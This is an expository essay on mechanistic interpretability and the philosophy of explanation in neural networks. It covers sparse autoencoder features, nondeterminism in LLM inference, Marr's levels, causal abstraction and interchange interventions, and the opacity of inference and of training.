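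The autoencoder's penalty for using many features can favour combined features. Suppose "blue" has the direction (1, 0), "square" has the direction (0, 1), and a blue square produces the activations (1, 1). Rebuilding these activations takes both features at strength 1, so if the penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths, it is 2λ. A single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between them could rebuild the same activations at strength 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore has a lower loss with the combined feature, even if the network itself represents colour and shape separately.

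To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Some features duplicated what the smaller autoencoder already had and made its reconstructions worse. Others improved its reconstructions, so the smaller autoencoder had lacked some information. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in an autoencoder with 768.

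They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of such pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the Einstein feature may contain information that its pieces leave out.

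Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders of the same size, changing only the random starting weights. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret, so a researcher who trains one autoencoder will miss meaningful features that another would have found. Larger autoencoders had less overlap than smaller ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were approaching a true list of the model's features. Autoencoders of an older design had more overlap.

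Later work suggests that the disagreement is less serious than it seems from the 30% figure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because GPT-2 is a smaller model and these autoencoders had an eighth as many features. The features that almost never reappeared were mostly triggered by punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them did little harm to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as they did stable features.

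Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of the network's possible activations but divided it up differently. Two surveyors can likewise describe every point in the same field using different axes, one measuring distance north and east of a post and the other distance north-east and north-west.

A researcher who finds an Einstein feature has found a pattern of activations that correlates with Einstein. The researcher needs further experiments to find out whether the network uses that pattern as one item or uses its parts separately. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that such features do not establish what a network's mechanisms are. They also point to studies in which a procedure stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes while the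 components that carried it out changed. Researchers may be able to agree on what a network does at each step without agreeing on what its parts are.

### Errors in code and memory

Ordinary software sits between the network and the chip, and it can depart from the procedure its programmers intended. Cosmologists did not know about the coding errors in CLASS and CAMB, the packages in Creel's example, until they compared the two. The comparison worked because the same model can be implemented in more than one way, and if two implementations give different answers, at least one of them is wrong.

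Creel also describes errors that lie outside the programmer's own code. Python's ready-made functions for integration accept many types of data, but may not handle them the way the programmer expects. The program then returns a plausible number without warning. To find the mistake, the programmer has to look up how somebody else wrote the function.

Hardware can fail even when all the code is right. Creel's example is balloon-borne telescopes that measure radiation from the early universe. At the altitude where these telescopes fly, cosmic rays can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. In binary, 37 is 100101, and changing the first digit to 0 turns it into 5. A cash register with this fault, adding 37 and 25, would show 30 instead of 62, although its algorithm and wiring were correct. The balloon teams use circuits that resist such changes and can detect and repair those that occur.

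The same fault could do more damage to a neural network. In the standard 32-bit format, changing one particular bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while changing the last bit makes almost no difference. An engineer who studied a clean copy of the weights would find nothing wrong, because finding the fault requires knowing what was in the machine's memory during the run.

### When the hardware resembles the network

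The neuromorphic chips Zednik discusses, whose design imitates networks of neurons, bring the network and physical implementations closer together. If a few units detect a feature and those units have their own components on the chip, finding the units also reveals where in the hardware the detection happens. An engineer could then change the network's behaviour by removing or replacing a component. Zednik points out that engineers also need to know about the hardware when they choose a chip, since neuromorphic chips can be faster and use less power.

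Zednik asks which country holds customers' data. That location can also indirectly affect an output, because data centres can have different chips, and the type of chip can affect a language model's answer.

### The same prompt, different answers

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a separate program picks one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text, but in practice it often produces different text.

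Rounding can make a computer's total depend on the order in which it adds numbers, because it stores them with limited precision. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078, so anything in between has to be rounded.

- Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
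- Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls rounding an incomplete explanation for why the answers vary, because a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order will round them in the same way. The order changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may divide up the additions differently depending on the batch's size. The company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main cause in September 2025. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it explains that batch size varies with the number of requests on the server. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

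The company ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's community forum. The blogger msuiche adds in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* that the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens.

A tiny difference matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run. On another run, "have" came out ahead, with 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". Once the model writes a different word, the rest of its output can change too.

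Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, which combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The differences were largest in models that reason at length before answering. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. The length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. On a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of its answers diverged in BF16, but only 2.2% did in a 32-bit format.

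These differences also matter above temperature zero, when a program picks tokens partly at random. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats them as shifts in the model's token probabilities, which can affect its performance.

### Making the answers repeatable

The variation requires both rounding and a changing order of operations, so engineers can reduce it by addressing either one. Using 32-bit numbers throughout makes rounding errors much smaller but doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and the model used 34% less memory than with 32-bit numbers throughout.

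Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the low-level programs so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical, though more slowly. A later project, LLM-42, generates text in the usual fast way, checks it, and goes back where the check fails. Its overhead depends mainly on how many requests need repeatable answers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from this work that the lack of exact repeatability is a solvable engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit.

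Not every server uses these methods, and the variation persists. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B answered one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. The answer changed only in a batch of eight, starting at the 58th token. A test of one prompt shows that the problem still occurs, but not how often. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explores training models further so that their top two tokens are less often nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues instead that variation in a model's answers is valuable and that engineers should not try to eliminate it.

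### When not knowing the implementation is harmless

People who dismiss implementation in machine learning because most networks run on standard chips mean the physical implementation. Zednik describes the temptation to do this and compares it with the view, once common among cognitive scientists, that the brain's physical structure was irrelevant to explaining the mind. For many purposes the dismissal is reasonable. We can understand how a network adds by rotation, or why it assigns "know" and "have" about equal probability, without knowing which chip it ran on.

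Ignoring the implementation is a mistake when the question is about a particular run. Someone who wants to know why a model solved a problem on Monday and failed on Tuesday may need the batch size, the type of chip and the number format, which even a complete account of the weights would not include. A researcher who reruns a user's prompt to trace the features behind an answer, and gets a different answer, may need the same details.

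Emily Sullivan argues that implementation rarely matters to what scientists can learn from a model. Her argument is mainly about how code realizes a procedure, which is closer to the network implementation. In ordinary software, a user who already knows the procedure can often ignore the code. Users of a trained network usually don't know the procedure, because nobody wrote it down, so they have to look for it in the weights and activations. If they can't tell which of these matter, they probably won't find it. Even those who know the procedure need to find the parts that carry it out before they can change it, as the researchers did when they removed trees from pictures of churches.

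## Whether the three levels come apart in a neural network

Creel and Humphreys disagree about whether someone can have one form of transparency without the others. In a neural network, someone can easily know the procedure without knowing the weights, or know the chip and batch size without knowing the procedure. The disputed case is a person who can follow every weight and activation but still does not know the algorithm. Creel allows for this case, but on her reading Humphreys does not.

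Research on brains suggests that such a person could exist. He and colleagues point out that a complete map of the neurons and connections of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, was not enough to describe how its nervous system produces its behaviour. But this is a weak test, because the map does not record what the neurons do. Neural networks allow a stronger test, because researchers can record every activation and change any of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, observe that scientists can only imagine having such access to a brain. Even with that access, someone who wants to know the algorithm has to work out which network states correspond to which of its steps.

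### Testing a match by swapping activations

Causal abstraction is a theory of that correspondence. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's states has the same effects as changing the matching variables in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general mathematics.

Geiger and colleagues use a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It has two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. Two diamonds followed by a smiling face and a frowning face would get a no. One algorithm for the puzzle is:

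1. Set *B₁* to "same" or "different" by comparing the first pair.
2. Set *B₂* to "same" or "different" by comparing the second pair.
3. Answer yes if *B₁* and *B₂* agree.

The following network, simplified from one of theirs, solves the puzzle when each object is a 0 or a 1. Its first four units, *H₁* to *H₄*, compute *x₁ − x₂*, *x₂ − x₁*, *x₃ − x₄* and *x₄ − x₃*, and replace negative results with zero. If the first pair matches, *H₁* and *H₂* are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. *H₃* and *H₄* do the same for the second pair. Two more units compute (*H₁ + H₂*) − (*H₃ + H₄*) and (*H₃ + H₄*) − (*H₁ + H₂*), again replacing negatives with zero. The output is the sum of these two units, and an output of 0 means yes.

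An *alignment map* pairs each variable with the parts of the network that stand for it. Here, *H₁* and *H₂* together stand for *B₁*, and *H₃* and *H₄* together stand for *B₂*. To test the map, a researcher performs an *interchange intervention*, which means running the network on one input, replacing some of its activations with those from a run on another input, and letting the network finish.

| Run | Input | *B₁* | *B₂* | *H₁* to *H₄* | Output |
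|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | Same | Different | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 (no) |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Different | Same | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 (no) |
| Base with *H₃* and *H₄* from the source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | Same | Same | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 (yes) |

The algorithm predicts the yes in the last row, because *B₁* and *B₂* now agree. Neither original run gave a yes, so the swap cannot have copied that answer from one of them.

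*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The 16 possible inputs give 16 × 16 = 256 ways to choose a base and a source. With this map, the prediction is right for all 256. With a map that assigned *B₂* to *H₃* alone, it would be right for only 168 (66%), because *H₃* stays at 0 when the second pair is 0 and 1. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an accuracy of 100% means that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower figure measures how closely the algorithm approximates an exact abstraction. In a large network, researchers can try only a sample of swaps.

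### Variables that share units

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own unit. Suppose that "same" counts as 1 and "different" as 0, and that one unit holds *p = B₁ + B₂* while another holds *q = B₁ − B₂*. In the base run, *B₁* = 1 and *B₂* = 0, so *p* and *q* are both 1. In the source run, *B₁* = 0 and *B₂* = 1, so *p* is 1 and *q* is −1. Copying *q* from the source run into the base run would change both variables, and copying *p* would change neither.

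A researcher can solve this by describing the two activations in new coordinates, (*p + q*)/2 and (*p − q*)/2, which recover *B₁* and *B₂*. Swapping *B₂* alone and converting the result back then gives *p* = 2 and *q* = 0. Apart from a change of scale and direction, this is a rotation of the axes. Geiger and colleagues tested a network trained to solve the puzzle of the two pairs. They found no groups of units that matched *B₁* and *B₂*, but they found both variables after rotating the activations in a layer.

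Geiger and colleagues propose that a network implements an algorithm if someone can redescribe its activations in new coordinates, group those coordinates into the algorithm's variables, and find that interventions on the network and the algorithm have matching effects. The definition leaves open which redescriptions to allow, and most of the difficulty is in deciding that.

### How many algorithms fit one small network

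*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether tests like these single out one explanation. The researchers used networks small enough for a computer to try a huge number of candidate explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, and it computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true. XOR can be computed from simpler logical operations in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

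The researchers searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they deleted units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 remaining parts, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The number is so large partly because the same activations can fit different gates. For example, a unit that adds its two inputs has an activation of 0 when both are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. The unit computes OR if an activation of 1 or more counts as "true", and AND if only 2 does. Both readings describe the unit correctly, and each gives a different algorithm if the later units can be read consistently with it.

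Starting from the algorithm, the researchers took two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed and looked for groups of units that passed the interchange test with 100% accuracy. They found 159 matches, including some for both formulas.

These totals overstate the disagreement because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. A network can carry a value unchanged through both hidden layers, and then both locations are correct. The perfect scores for two different formulas are harder to explain away, unless the network follows both at once.

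Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

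The results support Creel against Humphreys. Méloux and colleagues could trace every step in these networks, and tracing gave them thousands of candidate algorithms. They had enough time and information about the network, but no standard for choosing among the candidates. The results also pose a problem for Creel, because her notion of functional transparency assumes that there is one algorithm to know.

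Méloux and colleagues argue that choosing the simplest explanation would not be enough, because it would mean rejecting a completely different algorithm just because it uses one more unit. They also consider the view that having many candidate explanations may not matter if each one lets engineers predict and control the network. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

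### Maps that match almost any algorithm

The networks that Méloux and colleagues tested were tiny, and they looked for variables in groups of units. The number of matching algorithms grows much further if the alignment map can be as complicated as one likes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under five conditions, a network matches *every* algorithm for the task it performs:

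- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

A network whose first layer only copies its inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose it receives the four objects from the puzzle and works out the answer in one later step. When the input is 1, 1, 0, 1, the first layer holds the same four numbers and has compared nothing. But a researcher can redescribe them as *x₁*, *x₃*, *B₁* and *B₂*, which here are 1, 0, "same" and "different". This loses no information, since *x₁* and *B₁* determine *x₂*, and *x₃* and *B₂* determine the fourth object. Changing *B₂* to "same" and converting back gives 1, 1, 0, 0, and the network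 then answers yes, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too, so the accuracy is 100%. The researcher made the comparisons when converting the numbers, before the network had made any.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer could find such maps in practice. They compared maps that picked out individual units, maps that rotated the activations, and maps that were neural networks and could apply reversible non-linear transformations to the activations.

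They began with a small network trained on a version of the pairs puzzle in which each object was a list of four numbers. With rotations, the match to the comparison algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which looks like evidence about where the network makes its comparisons. With non-linear maps, that evidence disappeared because the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The non-linear maps even reached more than 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would get about 50%.

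The theorem does not guarantee that a computer can find the map for every algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object and computes the answer from it, and all three kinds of map stayed near 50% accuracy. They attribute this to the limited size of their non-linear map.

The results were more extreme for language models. Sutter and colleagues tested models from the Pythia family with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. Only the larger models had learned to do this. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. The non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size when the models' weights were still random.

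A model with random weights cannot complete these sentences, so the skill must have come from the map. Powerful diagnostic classifiers can also supply a skill that the model lacks. Researchers adopted interventions partly to avoid this problem, but Sutter and colleagues show that interventions have it too when the map is powerful.

### What gives "implements" its content

One remedy is to allow only simple maps. A rotation cannot compute whether two numbers match, so allowing only rotations rules out the trick with the copied inputs. Rotations also gave more believable results in the language models. In the model with 410 million weights, their accuracy rose at about the same time as the model learned the task, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start of training.

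However, restricting maps to rotations assumes that networks store information linearly, and some do not. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences by storing each symbol's position in the size of its activation pattern, which no rotation can separate from the symbol. They know of no such case in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues also found that a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so even a rotation may perform part of the computation. They could not justify preferring linear maps in general, and recommend deciding case by case.

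Another remedy is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to build it, because a map that has only memorised which states go with which answers should fail on them. When Sutter and colleagues built a map with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low. The new inputs have to be different in kind, because the researchers' non-linear maps often did well on new examples of a familiar kind. This test is more convincing than a limit on complexity alone because it does not depend on an assumption about how networks store information.

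Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm under any map, even a contrived one, because the map still gives someone a way to control the network. But they deny that every such match explains anything, because an explanation should help predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing the pairs, we expect the same child to solve it with arrows that point up or down. A match between an algorithm and a network that holds for faces but fails for arrows gives no basis for a similar prediction. They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

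The disagreement is partly over the word "implements". Someone who uses it in the minimal sense has to add that most implementations are uninteresting, while someone who includes the restrictions in the definition can say that the random network implements nothing. Either way, researchers who claim that a network follows an algorithm need to state which maps they allowed and which new inputs they tried.

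### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Researchers may be able to tell whether two networks follow the same procedure without knowing what that procedure is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call this interpretive equivalence. They start by treating two procedures as the same if every network that carries out one also carries out the other.

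Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample:

1. Make an altered copy of each network by changing parts that play no role in the task.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its own copy or to those of the second network. Activations are close if a linear transformation can turn one set into the other.
3. Do the same starting from the second network.
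4. Repeat for *n* rounds, and let *s* be the number of times a network was closer to its own copy.

The score, called congruity, is 1 − |*s/n* − 1|. Ten rounds (*n* = 10) give 20 comparisons. If each network is always closer to its own copy, *s* is 20 and the score is 0. If the copy is closer in only half the comparisons, *s* is 10 and the score is 1, because the other network is as good a match as the copy.

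Sun and Toneva first tried the method on networks whose procedures they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four that sorted the list and two that counted, and built 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same procedure had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

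They then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Sun and Toneva could not explain why a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a model with 160 million weights and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion.

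The method avoids the search for an algorithm, but it still depends on choices that caused difficulty earlier. Researchers need to know which parts matter to the task before they can alter the others, and Méloux and colleagues found that many different circuits can qualify as the parts that matter. The comparison also assumes that linear transformations are the right measure of similarity. The method's success with the hand-written procedures is good evidence that these choices can work, at least in purpose-built networks.

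A person who used only this method could know that two networks share an algorithm without being able to describe a single step of it.

### Levels that depend on the choice of parts

McClamrock raised a more basic doubt about Marr's levels in 1991. He argued that they are three kinds of question we can ask about a system once we have divided it into parts, and that the answers depend on how we divide it. In the network for the pairs puzzle, "compare the first pair" is one step of the algorithm, and *H₁* and *H₂* implement it. But the comparison has its own algorithm, which is to subtract each number from the other and replace negative results with zero. So the fact that *H₁* computes *x₁ − x₂* belongs to the implementation level if we treat the comparison as a single step, and to the algorithmic level if we divide the comparison further.

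Sun and Toneva ran into the same problem when they tried to define sameness of procedure. They use the term "interpretation" instead of "algorithm" because an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and their definition gave absurd results without one. The choice of level matters for their scores, since a score of 0.43 fits four procedures that all sort the list but do so in different ways.

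*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of biology. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane, and neither is the more correct description of the mechanism. The paper criticises interpretability researchers for assuming that a network has one true set of parts. If there is no such set, it is not a failure for sparse autoencoders of different sizes to divide the same features differently. Researchers should choose the division that best suits their purpose, such as controlling the network's outputs or detecting deception.

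This is a good answer to disagreements that come from different purposes or amounts of detail, but it does not answer Méloux and colleagues, who kept both fixed and still found conflicting algorithms.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* adds that the boundaries between Marr's levels were already uncertain in research on people. Allen Newell and John Anderson both proposed splitting the algorithmic level into the algorithm and the mental architecture that runs it. The line between the functional and algorithmic levels has also blurred, because some psychologists now study which mental processes make the best use of limited time and effort. The same overlap occurs in a language model that can reason at length before it answers. Questions about the best solution usually belong to the functional level, but how much text the model should write before answering is a question about the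 best procedure, and procedures belong to the algorithmic level.

### Processes that are their own simplest description

Marr acknowledged that his scheme might not suit every problem. In a 1977 essay on artificial intelligence, he called a theory Type 1 if it explains what a system computes and why, separately from any algorithm. He thought some problems might have only a Type 2 theory, because many processes solve them by acting at the same time and their interaction "is its own simplest description". His example was protein folding.

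If a network were like this, separating its levels would not be useful. Someone could still distinguish the function from the weights, but the only accurate account of the procedure would be the full list of interactions. Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compression implies something close to this for networks that classify photographs. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* reports that some psychologists who model the mind with neural networks have gone further and argued that much human behaviour may have no functional explanation.

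Marr also saw that it would be hard to show that a problem is Type 2, since failing to find a simpler theory does not prove that none exists. Networks trained on clock-style (modular) addition seemed to have no simple structure until Nanda and colleagues found that they add by rotating around a circle. Ordinary addition in language models may be an intermediate case if the models use a bag of heuristics, because each rule would be simple to state but the number of rules would make the whole hard to describe.

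### In defence of the levels

Bechtel and Shagrir defend the three levels by arguing that each provides information that the others do not. This can be true even if the levels are not independent and answers at one level constrain answers at another. In their example of an eye-movement circuit, the connections limit what the circuit could compute but do not explain why it should integrate.

He and colleagues apply the same defence to neural networks. They argue that the levels are useful because they have to be consistent with one another. Knowing the function narrows the search for algorithms, and knowing the hardware rules out algorithms that it could not run. An inconsistency between levels is a sign that something needs more investigation.

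One of their supporting examples is weaker. They say that nobody could discover the rules of flocking by studying a single bird, and conclude that research should begin at the functional level. But a flock is larger than a bird, and Bechtel and Shagrir warned against confusing Marr's levels with differences in size. The example shows that researchers should sometimes study the group, but not whether they should begin with the group's function, its procedure or its parts.

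Geiger and colleagues give a better example, in which a network solves the pairs puzzle but treats one pair of different shapes as the same. The network might be following the comparison algorithm and making a mistake, or correctly following an algorithm that includes this exception. By the strict definition of "implements", it implements the algorithm with the exception. Geiger and colleagues think that the simpler comparison algorithm may still explain more, for instance if a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and corrects it. Choosing between the two algorithms requires knowing what the network is for, which is a functional question that a person cannot answer from the weights.

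This defence keeps the three kinds of question separate but drops the claim that researchers can answer each in isolation. The levels are more tightly coupled in a trained network than Marr expected, because researchers can't recognise the algorithm in the weights without some idea of the function.

### Where mechanistic interpretability belongs

Researchers disagree about which of Marr's levels mechanistic interpretability addresses, a sign that the levels are not easy to apply to networks. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that experiments with prompts deserve as much respect as experiments on a model's internals. They use Marr's levels to divide the work between the two, but other writers divide it differently.

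| Source | Level or levels |
|---|---|
| *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* | Implementation, including circuits, swapped activations and sparse autoencoders |
| Holtzman and Tan | Mainly implementation, meeting research on prompts at the algorithmic level |
| He and colleagues | Mostly implementation so far, with some algorithmic work |
| *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* | Algorithmic, divided into the study of representations and the study of operations on them |
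| *Understanding Large Language Models* | Both implementation and algorithmic, for explainable AI in general |

Part of the disagreement is about whether weights and activations count as implementation. *Understanding Large Language Models* treats computer hardware as the substrate and says we understand it very well, which would leave interpretability little to discover at that level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* treats the artificial neurons as the substrate, and there is a great deal to discover about them.

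The writers also differ over whether to classify research by what scientists examine or by what they learn. Holtzman and Tan's example of success at the implementation level is the work of Nanda and colleagues on clock-face addition, who examined weights and activations but discovered an algorithm. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* instead recommends inferring algorithms from behaviour. For instance, models that describe pictures tend to mix up the colours and shapes of objects when a picture contains several, which suggests that they process the objects in parallel. On this scheme, researchers study the algorithm from outside the network and the implementation from inside. This conflicts with Zednik's scheme, in which how-questions and where-questions both require looking inside.

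Classifying claims by level is clearer than classifying methods. He et al. give an example from grammar. "This model can complete sentences grammatically" is a functional claim. "It finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and chooses the verb to match" is an algorithmic claim, and "these neurons encode whether the subject is plural" is an implementation claim. One experiment that swaps activations between a singular sentence and a plural one could provide evidence for both the algorithmic and the implementation claims.

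Hu and colleagues recommend treating even the choice of level as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds to plural subjects could remove it and check whether the rest of the layer still encodes whether the subject is plural. If it does, the claim about that neuron was too narrow, though the claim about the algorithm may still be correct.

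## Opacity of inference and opacity of training

Creel invited others to subdivide functional transparency, which covers both a trained network's algorithm and the one that trained it. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, does so with two definitions:

- A network is *inference-opaque* if experts cannot say, "upon inspection", why in general it gives an output *y* for an input *x*.
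- A network is *training-opaque* if experts cannot say, upon inspection, how in general its training data led to its weights.

Søgaard leaves structural and run opacity aside and places both opacity of inference and opacity of training within Creel's functional form. He compares them to two ways a doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis. She can point to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or she can say that the patient has the same symptoms as earlier patients who had cancer.

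It is hard to explain how training produced a particular network. How much an example changes the weights depends on the network's error on it at that moment. Two networks with different starting weights will therefore learn most from different examples, even if they see the same examples in the same order.

### Adding one property at a time

Writers have blamed the opacity of deep networks on five properties: size, continuity, nonlinearity, instrumentality and incrementality. Søgaard tests which of these are enough to cause opacity by adding one to a small model that everyone finds transparent and considering whether the model becomes opaque. Removing a property from an opaque network would be a worse test, because the other properties could keep the network opaque even if the removed one was also enough to cause opacity.

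He starts with two kinds of model. One is the decision tree, which is a series of questions. His example sorts coloured shapes, putting red cylinders and blue boxes in class 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders in class 0.

A Naive Bayes model multiplies how common each class is by how often each feature occurs in that class. Suppose the two classes are equally common, 90% of the items in class 1 are boxes, half of those in class 0 are boxes, and the rest are cylinders. A box scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for class 1 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for class 0, so the model chooses class 1. A cylinder scores 0.05 and 0.25, so the model chooses class 0. (Søgaard prints a frequency of 0.1 for cylinders in class 0, which would make them a tie, but 0.5 gives the result he reports.)

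| Property added | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has a great many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Its values vary smoothly | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its output is not just a weighted sum of its inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its internal variables have no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | It learns from a few examples at a time | No | Yes, if their order affects the result |

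Søgaard illustrates the effect of size with a hypothetical Naive Bayes model that judges film reviews. If a short review contains four positive words and two negative ones, a person can say that the four outweighed the two. In a review with thousands of each, nobody could keep track of them. But someone can still calculate each number in the model separately, as a frequency in the training data, so size does not make the training opaque.

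*Continuity.* Naive Bayes models already use probabilities, which vary continuously, and people understand small ones.

*Nonlinearity.* Small decision trees are nonlinear and easy to follow. Søgaard also chains together two rules like those that network units use:

1. If *x* is more than 30, replace it with 3*x* + 4.
2. If the result is more than 15, multiply it by 4 and add 3.

An input of 10 stays at 10, 20 becomes 83, and 40 becomes 124 and then 499. With a little work, a reader can find the three formulas, *x*, 4*x* + 3 and 12*x* + 19. A long chain would be much harder, but Søgaard attributes the difficulty to its size.

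Scientists often combine several quantities into one. They multiply volume by density to get mass, and mass by velocity to get momentum. A decision tree with a question about mass is no harder to understand than one with questions about volume and density.

Incremental training can make a model's final weights depend on the order of its examples. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the target in each example. If the targets are 4 and then 8, the weight moves to 2 and then 5. If they are 8 and then 4, it moves to 4 and stays there. Averaging the two targets would give 6 in either order. Søgaard considers even a network with two weights training-opaque, because a huge number of examples may have moved each weight and engineers don't usually record their order. He makes an exception for procedures such as ID5R, which learns from one example at a time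 but builds the same decision tree whatever the order.

He argues that how a network learned makes no difference to its inference-opacity. Engineers start training from random weights, so with enormous luck they could draw exactly the weights that another network reached through training. The two networks would be equally hard to understand, although only one was trained. This counts against Duede's view that autonomous development makes a deep network's algorithm unknowable, because the untrained network would have the same algorithm without having developed it.

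### What experts may inspect

Søgaard's verdict on incremental training depends on what "upon inspection" allows experts to examine. If they may examine only the finished model, Naive Bayes is training-opaque too, because they can't tell from a frequency of 0.9 which examples produced it. For Naive Bayes to count as transparent, they must also have the training data. But if they have the starting weights and the order of the examples too, they can replay the training of a two-weight network step by step. In the one-weight example, "4, then 8" completely explains the final value of 5. For a tiny network, the obstacle is a missing record of the starting weights and example order, which engineers could easily keep.

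Even with a complete record, the training of a large network would remain opaque. Søgaard estimates that a summary of the training history must cover at least *m* × *n*² interactions, where *m* is the number of batches of examples and *n* the number of weights. With a million batches and a million weights, that is 10¹⁸ interactions. Size therefore contributes to training-opacity, though it is not the only cause.

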